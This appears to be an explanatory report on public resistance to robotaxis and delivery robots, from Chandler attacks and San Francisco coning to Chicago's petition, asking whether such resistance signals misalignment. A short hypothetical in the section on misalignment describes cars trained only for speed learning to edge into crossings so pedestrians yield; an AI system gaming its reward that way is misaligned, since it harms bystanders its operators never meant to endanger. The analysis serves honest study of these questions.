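# Public resistance to robotaxis and delivery robots as a signal of misalignment

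## What would it mean for public resistance to signal misalignment?

In January 2019, Arkansas Online published an article on at least 21 attacks on Waymo's self-driving test vans. It quoted Elizabeth O'Polka, a resident of Chandler, Arizona, who lived near where the vans were being tested. She complained that nobody had asked her family whether they wanted to join a "beta test".

People in other cities have since blocked driverless machines, damaged them and petitioned councils to restrict them. One can see these acts as obstacles to a useful technology, but also as information, because people who live beside a machine may notice something wrong with its behaviour that does not appear in its developer's statistics. Whether resistance is informative in this way depends partly on what counts as "wrong" and on how much resistance is expected to prove.

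### The machines and the people who assist them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside, though the Chandler vans still had an employee at the wheel as a backup. Passengers order the car through an app, and software steers and brakes. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox run robotaxis in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run them in China.

Waymo alone had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. The cars were in 15 American cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In California alone, they gave roughly 357,000 rides a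 week in September, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries food or parcels along pavements, either driving itself or steered by a remote operator. Starship, a company founded in Estonia, had more than 3,000 of them in eight countries in April 2026 and had completed 10 million deliveries, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). Serve Robotics (2026), which carries orders for Uber Eats and DoorDash, had 2,000 robots in 20 American cities at the end of 2025. It has kept expanding, most recently into three neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News's *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. Together, the two companies have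 roughly 5,000 robots. A firm total for all companies is harder to give. Avride, for example, which delivers for Uber Eats in Arlington, Virginia, declined to disclose the size of its local fleet, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026).

In June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would leave American university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. On city pavements, more of the people the robots pass will be bystanders than on a campus, where many are potential customers. Bystanders are people affected by a machine who are neither its customers nor its operators, such as pedestrians, residents and firefighters. Unlike customers, who accept the company's terms when they open the app, bystanders have not agreed to any terms.

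Robotaxis also depend on workers whom customers and bystanders don't see. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a car meets a situation it can't resolve, it sends a request to a worker, and its software can use or reject the worker's advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some belong to a US-based team that also deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

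*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey had questioned seven developers of autonomous vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. The California data fill part of that gap. Hubbard reported that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops between July and September 2026, about four stops for every 100 rides.

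"System" is best taken to include the vehicle, its software, its remote staff and the company's rules about where and when it runs, because people on the road are affected by all of these together. Markey's office cited a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Whether the software or the worker was at fault, the children at the bus stop were exposed to the combined behavior of both.

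### What counts as resistance

Resistance is any act meant to stop, slow or change a deployment. In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) uses Lapointe and Rivard's 2005 range from passive to active to aggressive resistance. A city official who keeps finding reasons to postpone a permit is resisting passively. San Francisco residents resisted actively when they wrote to the California regulator to oppose paid driverless rides. An aggressive example is a Denver man who, according to police, has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since September 2026 and obstructed them with traffic cones and his own Toyota (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*).

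Never taking a robotaxi is not in itself resistance in this sense. Many people who never ride are indifferent, and a regular passenger may still complain about the cars that block the bus stop. On Nordhoff's scale, however, acceptance and resistance are opposite ends of one line and non-use is the mark of resistance, so anyone who never rides would count as resisting.

It is hard to tell why someone acted from how forceful the act was. Nobody has established why the Denver man throws eggs. He may fear for his income, since his car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers, but that is a guess. An engineer would learn far more from a polite letter that names a junction, a time and what the robotaxi did.

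### What counts as misalignment

In writing about artificial intelligence, misalignment usually means that a system pursues something other than what its developer intended. Suppose a developer wants trips to be quick and courteous but rewards the software only for quickness during training, and the cars learn to edge into crossings so that pedestrians hold back. The cars are misaligned by the usual definition, because the developer never wanted them to do that.

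For bystanders, the sense of misalignment that matters is a gap between how a system behaves and how it ought to behave, judged by the interests of everyone affected and not only by its developer's aims. The usual definition compares the system's behaviour only with its designers' intentions. If the designers had known about the edging and approved of it because it shortened trips, that definition would not count it as misalignment, even though nothing would change for the pedestrian. The wider definition could still count it.

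The wider sense is harder to apply, because people disagree about what a car ought to do and their interests conflict, whereas an investigator can at least ask designers what they intended. A passenger with a bad hip wants the car to stop right outside the door, but the cyclist behind wants the bike lane clear. Counting bystanders means weighing their interests alongside the passenger's, without giving each of them a veto. The wider sense also covers incompetence, such as a car freezing at a junction. Researchers who keep to the usual sense would often say that the car has the right goal but lacks the ability to reach it, and would not call it misaligned, though the driver stuck behind has no reason to care about that distinction.

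### Three things that resistance may point to

It helps to sort objections to these machines by what would resolve them. In an execution failure, the system does not do what its developer intended, and the developer has to make it do so. With an omitted interest, the system does what its developer intended, but the developer left out something that bystanders reasonably care about. The developer then has to change the aim, because perfecting the existing behaviour would only add to the problem. A dispute over deployment is an objection to the terms on which the system is present at all, such as its effect on jobs, who consented, who profits or whom it monitors, and better driving would not resolve it.

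Some invented cases may make the sorting clearer:

- A robotaxi halts halfway through a left turn when a street sweeper crosses its path, and sits there for six minutes until a remote worker replies. The driver of the bus behind it files a complaint. The developer wanted the car to finish the turn, so this is an execution failure.
- Between rides, robotaxis circle one residential block all night, because the routing software keeps them close to likely customers. They break no law and touch nothing. Residents whose bedrooms face the street start putting their bins in the road. The developer had considered waiting times and the price of parking, but not sleep, and that is an omitted interest.
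- A delivery robot films the pavement to find its way, and the company keeps the video for a year. A woman tapes over the camera. If the year is what bothers her, the company has omitted an interest and could satisfy her by deleting the footage the same day. If she objects to a private company's camera passing her door at all, she is disputing the deployment. She may well hold both objections, and the tape looks the same either way.

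The second case has some factual support. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Mileage data cannot show whether that driving disturbed anyone.

Real complaints are often mixed, like the third. O'Polka's remark about the beta test concerns a lack of consent, which better driving would not have fixed. But she and her husband also told Arkansas Online that the trouble began when a van nearly hit their 10-year-old son, which sounds like an execution failure.

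It is debatable whether a dispute over deployment concerns misalignment at all. On a narrow reading, people who object to lost driving jobs have a quarrel with a company or a legislature, and they target the car because it is the part they can reach. On a broad reading, the system itself is doing something it should not when it operates in a place without the agreement of the people who live there. The choice between these readings matters a great deal, especially for the strongest version of the claim that resistance signals misalignment.

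### Three strengths of the claim

The weak version holds that resistance is a reason to investigate. This requires only that resistance be a signal, that is, an observation more likely when a fault exists than when none does. Such a signal can be well worth following up and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robotaxis behave badly in some correctable way in 10% of neighbourhoods. Suppose also that organised complaints arise in 60% of those neighbourhoods and in 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 neighbourhoods, 60 would have both a fault and complaints, and 180 would have complaints without a fault. The chance of a fault, given complaints, is then

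$$\frac{60}{60+180} = 25\%.$$

Complaints have raised the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%, so an investigator would still find nothing three times out of four. Whether to investigate anyway depends on how much time and money that would take and how bad the fault might be.

Inspections could support the weak version if they found faults more often where people have resisted than in similar places where they have not. Equal rates would count against it, as would a finding that complaints follow news coverage, or the number of people with time to write letters, and are unrelated to how the machines behave. A fair test has to include neighbourhoods without resistance, because someone who inspects only the places with complaints will find some faults but cannot tell whether the complaints were related to them.

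The middle version is the more ambitious claim that resistance reveals norms that formal performance metrics omit. California's regulator counts any contact between a robotaxi and something else as a collision, however minor, and on that measure Hubbard reported 6.0 collisions per million miles for Waymo in the third quarter of 2026. A car that blocks a driveway for ten minutes without touching anything adds nothing to that number. Anyone can count the minutes once somebody has pointed out that blocked driveways matter, and on this version the people who resist are sometimes the ones who point it out.

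Public resistance signals misalignment only if objectors are reacting to identifiable conduct, existing metrics miss that conduct, and other people share the norm behind the objection. The case would be stronger if unconnected groups in different cities complained of the same behaviour, or if complaints fell when a developer changed that behaviour while the crash rate stayed the same. It would be weaker if complaints rose and fell with recorded crashes, because the metrics would already capture the problem. It would also be weaker if people tolerated the same conduct from human drivers, since they would then seem less likely to be defending a general norm of the road. They could reply, though, that they expect more of a machine, or that they can wave at a human driver and get a response.

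The strong version of the claim is that resistance by itself shows the system is misaligned. Nordhoff mostly makes a weaker claim, that resistance can arise from legitimate concerns and deserves curiosity instead of stigma. But Nordhoff also describes a design process that stays open to negotiation "until the design no longer creates problems to any group". By that standard, a group's persistent objection would be enough to show that the design is unfinished.

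The strong version can be understood in two ways. It could be a claim about reliability, that resistance so rarely occurs without a fault that one may infer the fault directly. Investigators would then have to find a misalignment behind practically every episode, and a handful of well-documented episodes without one would refute the claim. Alternatively, it could be a claim about what misalignment is, that a system is not behaving as it ought if the people it affects refuse to accept it. No inspection of the cars could confirm or refute that. Its defenders would need to argue that refusal alone can make a system misaligned, and to say how many people must refuse and what follows when their neighbours want the service. Without such a threshold, one man throwing eggs at cars in Denver could make a fleet of more than 4,000 cars misaligned.

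## What have people done to robotaxis, and what reasons did they give?

The earliest well-documented attacks on driverless vehicles took place in Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo began testing its vans in 2017. The Arizona Republic reported on them in December 2018, and a Chandler detective then confirmed at least 21, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). Later incidents drew far more attention, but Chandler police recorded some of what the attackers said.

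### Rocks, a Jeep and a revolver in Arizona

Chandler residents threw rocks at Waymo's vans, chased them and swerved towards them. Around noon one day in October 2018, a man walked out of a park, slashed a tyre on a van waiting at a junction and left on foot. Some people attacked the vans repeatedly, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of hostile residents. Stern, in *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too*, mentions an elderly man who threw rocks on four occasions in one month.

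In August 2018, a 69-year-old man waved a revolver at a Waymo van and its backup driver. He told police that he despised driverless cars, and he brought up a death in neighbouring Tempe, where an Uber self-driving test car had hit and killed Elaine Herzberg that March as she crossed a street in the dark. A court later gave the man a year's supervised probation. His motive is among the clearest on record, but it concerned another company's car, and he is not reported to have named anything that a Waymo van had done. Still, a resident cannot inspect either company's software, so it isn't absurd to treat one developer's fatal crash as some evidence about another's cars.

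Police warned Erik O'Polka, whose wife made the "beta test" remark, in November 2018 after several reports that he had used his Jeep to try to run vans off the road, once by driving head-on at a van until it stopped abruptly. He told Arkansas Online that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife said that she might have forced vans to pull over so that she could yell at them, and that her husband "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of them. The couple's reasons therefore included a near miss with a child, a lack of consent and some amusement. The only reported evidence for the near miss is the couple's own account. Waymo might have been able to check it against video from its vans, but there is no report that it did.

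Another man, heavily drunk, stood in front of a van one evening and told police he was sick and tired of the vehicles driving in his neighbourhood. The Waymo employee inside declined to press charges and told the officer the company preferred to stop routing vehicles to the area. Police let the man off with a warning. If Waymo did reroute its vans, he got what he wanted without anyone finding out what had bothered him. The company would also have recorded no further trouble on that street, which could look like acceptance.

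Other backup drivers told police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute. Officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to hand over video, and in one case an employee said police would need a warrant. Waymo denied trying to avoid bad publicity and said it reported incidents it considered dangerous. *People are slashing tyres and throwing rocks at self-driving cars in Arizona* (Cuthbertson, 2018) reports that the Arizona Republic suspected many incidents had gone unreported, so the count of 21 is best read as a minimum.

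Waymo's main reply was that attacks were rare, given that its vans drove more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. At that pace, they would have covered about 18 million miles in two years, with one recorded attack for every 870,000 miles. The true rate was probably higher, because the fleet presumably drove less at the start and the police did not hear of every attack. Waymo's reply is still fair about the risk to a given van. But the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many residents minded the vans, since most people who dislike something in their street don't attack it.

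Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, told Arkansas Online that people were "lashing out justifiably" and compared the vans to strike-breakers. City officials had heard complaints about jobs, but none of the attackers quoted in that article mentioned jobs.

In Tempe, Stern found several more attacks in police reports. Two days after Herzberg's death, the driver of a Toyota Camry tailgated a Waymo van and tried to force it off the road. Police never found the Camry, so only the date connects the attack to the death. In June 2018 a man in a white PT Cruiser followed another van, brandished a metal pipe at its driver, shaped his hand into a gun and pointed at his glove box. A week later the same man harassed two vans in Chandler. A Waymo representative told police that his behaviour was causing drivers to switch from automated to manual driving, which would have reduced testing of the automated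 system.

Attacks continued after the publicity faded. The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021) describes people throwing eggs and ice cream cones at vans in 2020, including a man who followed the vans in his car all day to hit several of them.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, a General Motors company. A car with a cone on its bonnet flashes its lights and stays put until somebody removes the cone. The group called its campaign the Week of Cone and timed it for a state vote, then due on 13 July, on whether the two companies could expand their paid service in the city. (The vote took place in August, and the companies won.)

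A Mission Local (2023) reporter went out on 8 July with four members of the group, who stopped three cars. On their busiest night that week they stopped about ten, although they sometimes stopped the same car twice. By August, the group had used traffic cones to stop cars dozens of times, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023).

Unlike most of the people in Arizona, the group explained its reasons at length. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the social media post announcing the campaign, in which the group complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, created more traffic and were a "surveillance nightmare". In a video, the group said "we do not consent to this". Members also opposed cars in general. They told Mission Local that their "enemies are cars, not people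 in cars", and in 2022 they had blocked ordinary vehicles parked in a bike lane.

People who want fewer cars of any kind would presumably object even to robotaxis that drove perfectly. The date of the vote is also enough to explain when the conings happened, so a weekly count of them would have reflected the regulator's calendar more than the cars' behavior. But people with a broad agenda can still report accurately on what they see, and the fire department was making similar complaints about blocked emergency vehicles. Safe Street Rebel also catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders by the two companies' cars. A developer could check that list, but couldn't tell from a cone on a bonnet what the car had done wrong.

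Under the group's own rules, members avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of junctions, left cones that marked real hazards where they were, and tried to avoid cars with passengers. On 8 July they put a cone on a Waymo with a woman inside because its windows were too dark to see through, and she swore at them. Afterwards they agreed to call out "clear" before placing a cone.

Waymo called the conings vandalism, said the group misunderstood how its cars worked and promised to notify the police. Cruise told Taylor that the effect on its fleet was small, but warned that obstructing cars could cause congestion for residents. The city's transport agency said it did not endorse anything that might disable more of the cars, and repeated its concerns about disabled cars holding up buses and emergency crews. The police had not said whether coning was a crime.

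Opinion on the street and online was split. A passing cyclist cheered Safe Street Rebel on, and an older pedestrian said that he wanted "a guy driving, not a robot". Several cyclists who commented on Mission Local's article disagreed because they found driverless cars safer to ride beside than cars with human drivers. These cyclists were among the people the group hoped to protect, so at least some of its objections were not widely shared even among cyclists.

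### Burned cars and slashed tyres

On the night of 10 February 2024, a crowd destroyed an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown, where thousands of people were celebrating the Lunar New Year. Witnesses told ABC7 that it started when a young man jumped on the bonnet (*Waymo car set on fire, vandalized in San Francisco's Chinatown, video shows*, 2024). About a dozen people joined in. One broke the windows with a skateboard, and somebody threw a firework inside.

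The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco's Chinatown* (2024) notes that tensions had risen since the previous autumn, when a Cruise car hit a woman and pinned her underneath. Neither of the witnesses ABC7 quoted mentioned that crash, though it is plausible background. One said the crowd acted "for really no reason at all", and the other blamed a mob mentality among a crowd of mostly young teenagers. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) identifies the suspect as a 14-year-old boy and gives no motive. The car had stopped in the middle of a crowded street, where it arguably should not have been, but nobody is on record as having burned it for that reason.

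The motive is just as unclear in a series of tyre slashings that June. Prosecutors charged a woman with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo cars over three days, and she pleaded not guilty. *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, asserts that the cars were targets "due to their autonomous nature". But authorities also accused her of damaging seven other vehicles, according to KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say*. She allegedly slashed the tyres of a tow truck that had come for her overdue rental car, and then those of five occupied vehicles. Her public defender said she was "in need of help and not jail". Of the 27 vehicles she was accused of damaging, 20 were Waymos, so she may well have sought them out, but neither the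 police nor the defence explained why.

By then Waymo was more willing to take legal action than it had been in Chandler. It said it was seeking to recover its losses from the slashings. The Independent also quotes a civil complaint in which Waymo accused a man of falsely saying that one of its cars had "rekt" his vehicle. Waymo said in the complaint that it was particularly sensitive to criticism of its safety because its business depends on attracting customers to an unfamiliar service.

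The largest burning of robotaxis took place in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids. People damaged at least six Waymo cars and burned some of them completely. Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown but kept operating them elsewhere in the region (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*).

Some evidence suggests that protesters chose the cars deliberately. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) reports that a group approached a row of parked Waymo cars, smashed the windows, slashed the tyres and set them alight. Some social media users said that protesters saw self-driving cars as part of a police surveillance state. This worry had a factual basis. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*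 describes how the city's police obtained video from a Waymo car while investigating a hit-and-run, then published it.

Other details suggest that Waymo was not the target. According to 404 Media (2025), the slogans visible in photographs and videos were curses against ICE, the immigration agency. People also wrecked rental scooters, and Mathews thought the cars and scooters might have been attacked only because they were nearby. De Guzman and Sutherland cite a Wall Street Journal report that part of the purpose was to block traffic, which any car could do. On balance, the claim that people lit the fires because of surveillance looks weak, since it comes mostly from commentators.

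The lack of a driver may also have mattered because it meant nobody would get hurt. Samuel Sinyangwe, a racial justice organiser, mocked the idea that burning "a robot car" was violence while police were shooting people with rubber bullets. If those who lit the fires thought similarly, they picked Waymos for being driverless, and a developer would learn nothing from the fires about how the cars drive.

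### People inside the cars

The vans that people threatened in Arizona had employees inside, who could have been hurt. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* reports that in July 2022 a pedestrian in Tempe jumped on the bonnet of a Waymo car and punctured its windscreen, and that the employee inside went to hospital but was not seriously injured. A man who filmed the aftermath thought the car had hit the pedestrian first, but he was guessing.

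Passengers have since replaced employees as the people at risk. Mathews recalls a man with a hatchet who chased Cruise cars around San Francisco, sometimes while they were carrying passengers. Some of the Waymos slashed in 2024 were also carrying people. In August 2025 the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over several attacks on Waymos. In one, he allegedly yelled incoherently and stomped in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside.

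Sherman Watson had a worse experience in May 2026, when two vandals attacked the Waymo he was riding in late at night in San Francisco and shattered the windscreen. For about ten minutes, he sat in the front seat, unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and thought his life was in danger. A human driver might have pulled away. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo refused to give him the footage and that police recorded the attack only as malicious mischief. Watson had accepted Waymo's terms as a customer, but other people's attack on the car left him with a complaint against the system.

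Fire endangers people outside the car too. During the Los Angeles protests, police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, which can harm firefighters and anyone standing nearby.

### Eggs in Denver

The Denver man began trapping and egging Waymo cars in September 2026, when the company opened its service there. Stumpf attributes the count of roughly 30 attacks to the police report, but a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) attributes it to Waymo and adds that a company investigator reported seven of the attacks to police. The count of roughly 30 may therefore be Waymo's own.

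Prosecutors declined to file charges, reasoning that the eggs did no damage and so there was probably no crime. Waymo disagrees, since it had to take cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning. The district attorney's spokesman said the office was still collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man responsible (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*).

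His Toyota comes from a fleet for drivers who work for Lyft, a rival of Waymo, and Tangermann suggests that he may hold a grudge against driverless competitors. The timing is consistent with that motive, but police have not identified him. The man who egged vans in Arizona in 2020 acted in much the same way and had no reported connection to ride-hailing.

Nobody appears to publish a systematic count of attacks on robotaxis. The OECD's monitor records individual incidents, and police reports cover only what people chose to report, so it is hard to say whether hostility is rising. Stumpf puts Waymo's driving at about 4 million miles a week, more than 20 times the distance its vans covered in Arizona in early 2019. At Chandler's rate of recorded attacks per mile, that would produce four or five attacks a week. Attacks could therefore make the news regularly even if the number per mile has stayed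 level or fallen.

### Petitions in Wuhan, protests in London

The best-known unrest outside the United States took the form of appeals to the authorities in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 13.7 million people. Baidu was running more than 500 robotaxis there by the summer of 2024 under the name Apollo Go. Taxi drivers petitioned the transport authority to limit the robotaxis, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024) reported that a rival taxi company also asked for restrictions, which set off a wider debate about technology and jobs. These accounts do not describe attacks on the cars.

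The drivers objected because they were worried about their income. *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* (Wu and Wang, 2024) quotes one of them as saying "Everyone will go hungry". There is less evidence that robotaxis had already reduced their income much, though drivers can object to a trend before it has ruined them. The Bangkok Post reports that four of 159 taxis, about 2.5%, had stopped operating since April because of falling income. Drivers also faced new competition from people who had turned to ride-hailing after losing jobs elsewhere. The driver quoted above had himself started that year because construction work had slowed.

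Wuhan residents also complained that the cars moved slowly and did not always react as a human driver would, and called them "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name, according to Fortune (2024). On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the cars froze at once, some on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous driving across the country, Fortune (2026) reported. In July 2024, by contrast, the central government had taken no public position on the drivers' outcry. This sequence suggests that a visible breakdown influenced the authorities more than the petition had, though other things may have changed in the almost two years between them.

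Drivers in London protested before the planned robotaxi service had begun. Private hire drivers disrupted a London Assembly committee on 24 June 2026 while it was hearing from Waymo and Wayve, a British developer, according to TaxiPoint's *Private hire drivers HALT London Assembly meeting in protest*. Morning Star's *Concerns raised about congestion and job losses from rollout of robotaxis* (2026) reports that Uber drivers and gig workers also demonstrated in the borough of Brent over jobs and congestion. Waymo was already training cars on London's streets, but the protesters mainly objected to what a full service would do to their work.

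### Which kind of gap did each episode concern?

The table sorts the main episodes by the reasons the people involved gave. Where they gave none, it lists the motive as unknown, even if commentators have proposed one.

| Episode | Reason given | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The O'Polkas' Jeep, Chandler, 2018 | Near miss with their son; nobody asked them; amusement | Execution failure, if the near miss happened as they said; dispute over deployment |
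| Revolver, Chandler, 2018 | Hatred of driverless cars; the death in Tempe | Execution failure, but by Uber's car |
| Man standing in the road, Chandler, 2018 | Tired of vans in his neighbourhood | Unclear: omitted interest or dispute over deployment |
| Slashed tyre in Chandler; pipe and boulder threats in Tempe, 2018 | None reported | Unknown |
| Cones, San Francisco, 2023 | Blocked buses and emergency vehicles; surveillance; consent; opposition to cars | Execution failure and dispute over deployment |
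| Fire, Chinatown, February 2024 | None | Unknown |
| Tyre slashings, San Francisco, June 2024 | None | Unknown |
| Fires, Los Angeles, June 2025 | Slogans against immigration raids | Unknown; the slogans concern none of the three |
| Eggs, Denver, 2026 | None | Unknown; possibly a dispute over deployment |
| Petition, Wuhan, 2024 | Lost income | Dispute over deployment |
| "Silly radishes", Wuhan, 2024 | Slow, unhuman driving | Execution failure, or omitted interest if the caution was deliberate |
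| Protests, London, 2026 | Jobs and congestion | Mainly dispute over deployment |

Since Chandler, the people who did the most damage have explained themselves the least. Safe Street Rebel, which damaged almost nothing, gave interviews to reporters, while nobody has explained why the car in Chinatown was burned. This is partly because people who face prosecution have good reason to keep quiet, so their silence does not prove that they had no grievance. Either way, developers cannot tell from an unexplained fire what to correct.

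The table also has few examples of omitted interests, even though these matter most to the claim that resistance reveals norms that metrics leave out. One of the clearest examples became public only because a reporter was with Safe Street Rebel's members as they waited with their cones on 8 July 2023. In 45 minutes they counted about eight self-driving cars on the Wiggle, a flat, zigzagging route that cyclists use to avoid San Francisco's hills, and one member asked why the cars weren't taking any of the other roads. The cars did not have to break a law or hit anyone to prompt that question, and they may have been following exactly the route their developers intended.

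## Why have sidewalk delivery robots met opposition?

Sidewalk delivery robots share the pavement with pedestrians, who have nowhere else to walk. The robots can do far less damage than a car. The two companies that run them in Chicago both give a top speed of about 5 miles per hour, and Vignesh Ram of Serve Robotics said that a robot carries 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy (Jordan, 2025, *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*). The ratio depends on the assumed weights and speeds. A 150-pound robot at 5 miles per hour has about a thousandth of the energy of a two-ton car at 30. On either figure, a robot is very unlikely to kill anyone it bumps into.

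Most objections are about space. When a robot and a pedestrian meet on a narrow pavement, one of them has to give way, and some people can't easily do so. A wheelchair user may be unable to get down off the kerb, and a blind person with a cane may not know which way the robot will turn. Ainsley Harris, who lives in Chicago's Lincoln Park, goes out with a stroller, a labradoodle and a child on a bike. She told the Chicago Sun-Times (*What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them*, 2026) that she first found the robots "kind of cute" but liked them less the more she encountered them.

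The direct benefits go to other people. The customer gets dinner, and the restaurant may get a cheaper courier. Customers who dislike the robots can opt out of them in the app, but Harris has no way to avoid meeting them. The companies promise pedestrians fewer delivery cars on the road. But *Robots Among Us*, a paper from San José State University, points out that the robots will bring significant benefits only at scale, which means a lot of robots on the pavement. Pedestrians would therefore have to put up with more robots to get much of the promised reduction in cars.

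### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, proposed a pilot programme for delivery robots in July 2022, and the city council approved it that year. It extended a trial that Starship had run on a University of Illinois campus in the city, according to Grocery Dive. In the city's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), transport commissioner Gia Biagi said she wanted to know whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

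The city had made the convenience of bystanders part of the test before any robot arrived. A resident who later complains about having to step aside is therefore giving evidence on a question the city asked, whether or not the companies gave it much weight when they planned their routes.

Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, began deliveries in Chicago's West Loop, River West and Fulton Market in December 2024. Its co-founder Zach Rash said the robots would complement human drivers, not replace them, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). Serve followed in September 2025 with 50 robots across 14 neighbourhoods. The Sun-Times put the total at 100 in February 2026, though WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reported a month later that Serve alone was sending out about 75 a day. A person monitors each Coco robot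 at all times, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves, with human help when necessary.

### Josh Robertson's petition

Josh Robertson, a father in Lincoln Park and a Star Wars fan, told CBS News that his first thought about the robots was "Finally, droids are here" (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). Then, while he was walking with his family, one came towards them with its headlights on, and they instinctively got out of its way, as people do for vehicles. It bothered him that they had done this in a space meant for pedestrians.

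Robertson started a petition in the summer of 2025. On its web page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), he asks the city to pause the programme until the two departments in charge release their findings on safety and compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act, consider those findings and the effect on local jobs at a public hearing, and then set clear rules. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) called it a petition to end the programme. Robertson formally asks only for a pause, although some people who sign under the words "for people, not delivery robots" presumably want the robots gone.

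The clear rules he wants could protect an omitted interest, for example by limiting where a robot may stop. The requests for a hearing and a study of jobs are part of a dispute over deployment.

Robertson had hoped for 250 signatures. He had almost 2,500 by December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, and more than 4,300 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). The petition page also has an optional field where people can describe incidents.

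| Date | Names | Entries in the incident field | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | over 800 | not given | CBS News |
| 8 December 2025 | over 2,350 | over 350 | Axios |
| 12 February 2026 | over 3,400 | about 850 | Chicago Sun-Times |
| 17 February 2026 | over 3,600 | over 900 | No Sidewalk Bots |
| 20 March 2026 | about 3,700 | not given | WBEZ Chicago |
| 4 May 2026 | over 4,300 | over 1,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

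The number of names nearly tripled in the two weeks after the CBS report, when several other local outlets also covered the story. There is no sign that the robots behaved worse in those two weeks, so publicity probably explains most of the jump. Growth then slowed to about 100 new names in the month before 20 March, but picked up to about 600 in the six weeks after it, when two robots smashed bus shelters. Those crashes were real faults, but the videos also went viral, so it's hard to separate the effect of the faults on the second rise from that of the publicity.

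Obstruction was the biggest theme in the incident entries when CBS News reported on them, with robots stopping in the middle of pavements and crossings. Robertson said that people with wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected. Other entries described collisions with pedestrians, pets and cyclists, and a few mentioned robots getting in the way of emergency vehicles.

However, the thousand entries can't all be counted as incidents. Some people used the field to express worries about surveillance, everyone who filled it in had come to a page opposing the robots, and nobody appears to have checked the entries against the robots' video. Some individual cases are better documented. Anthony Jonas turned a corner near his home, stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches. Caity Collins, who works at a Lincoln Park restaurant, told Jordan that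 a robot had "rammed straight into the back of my leg".

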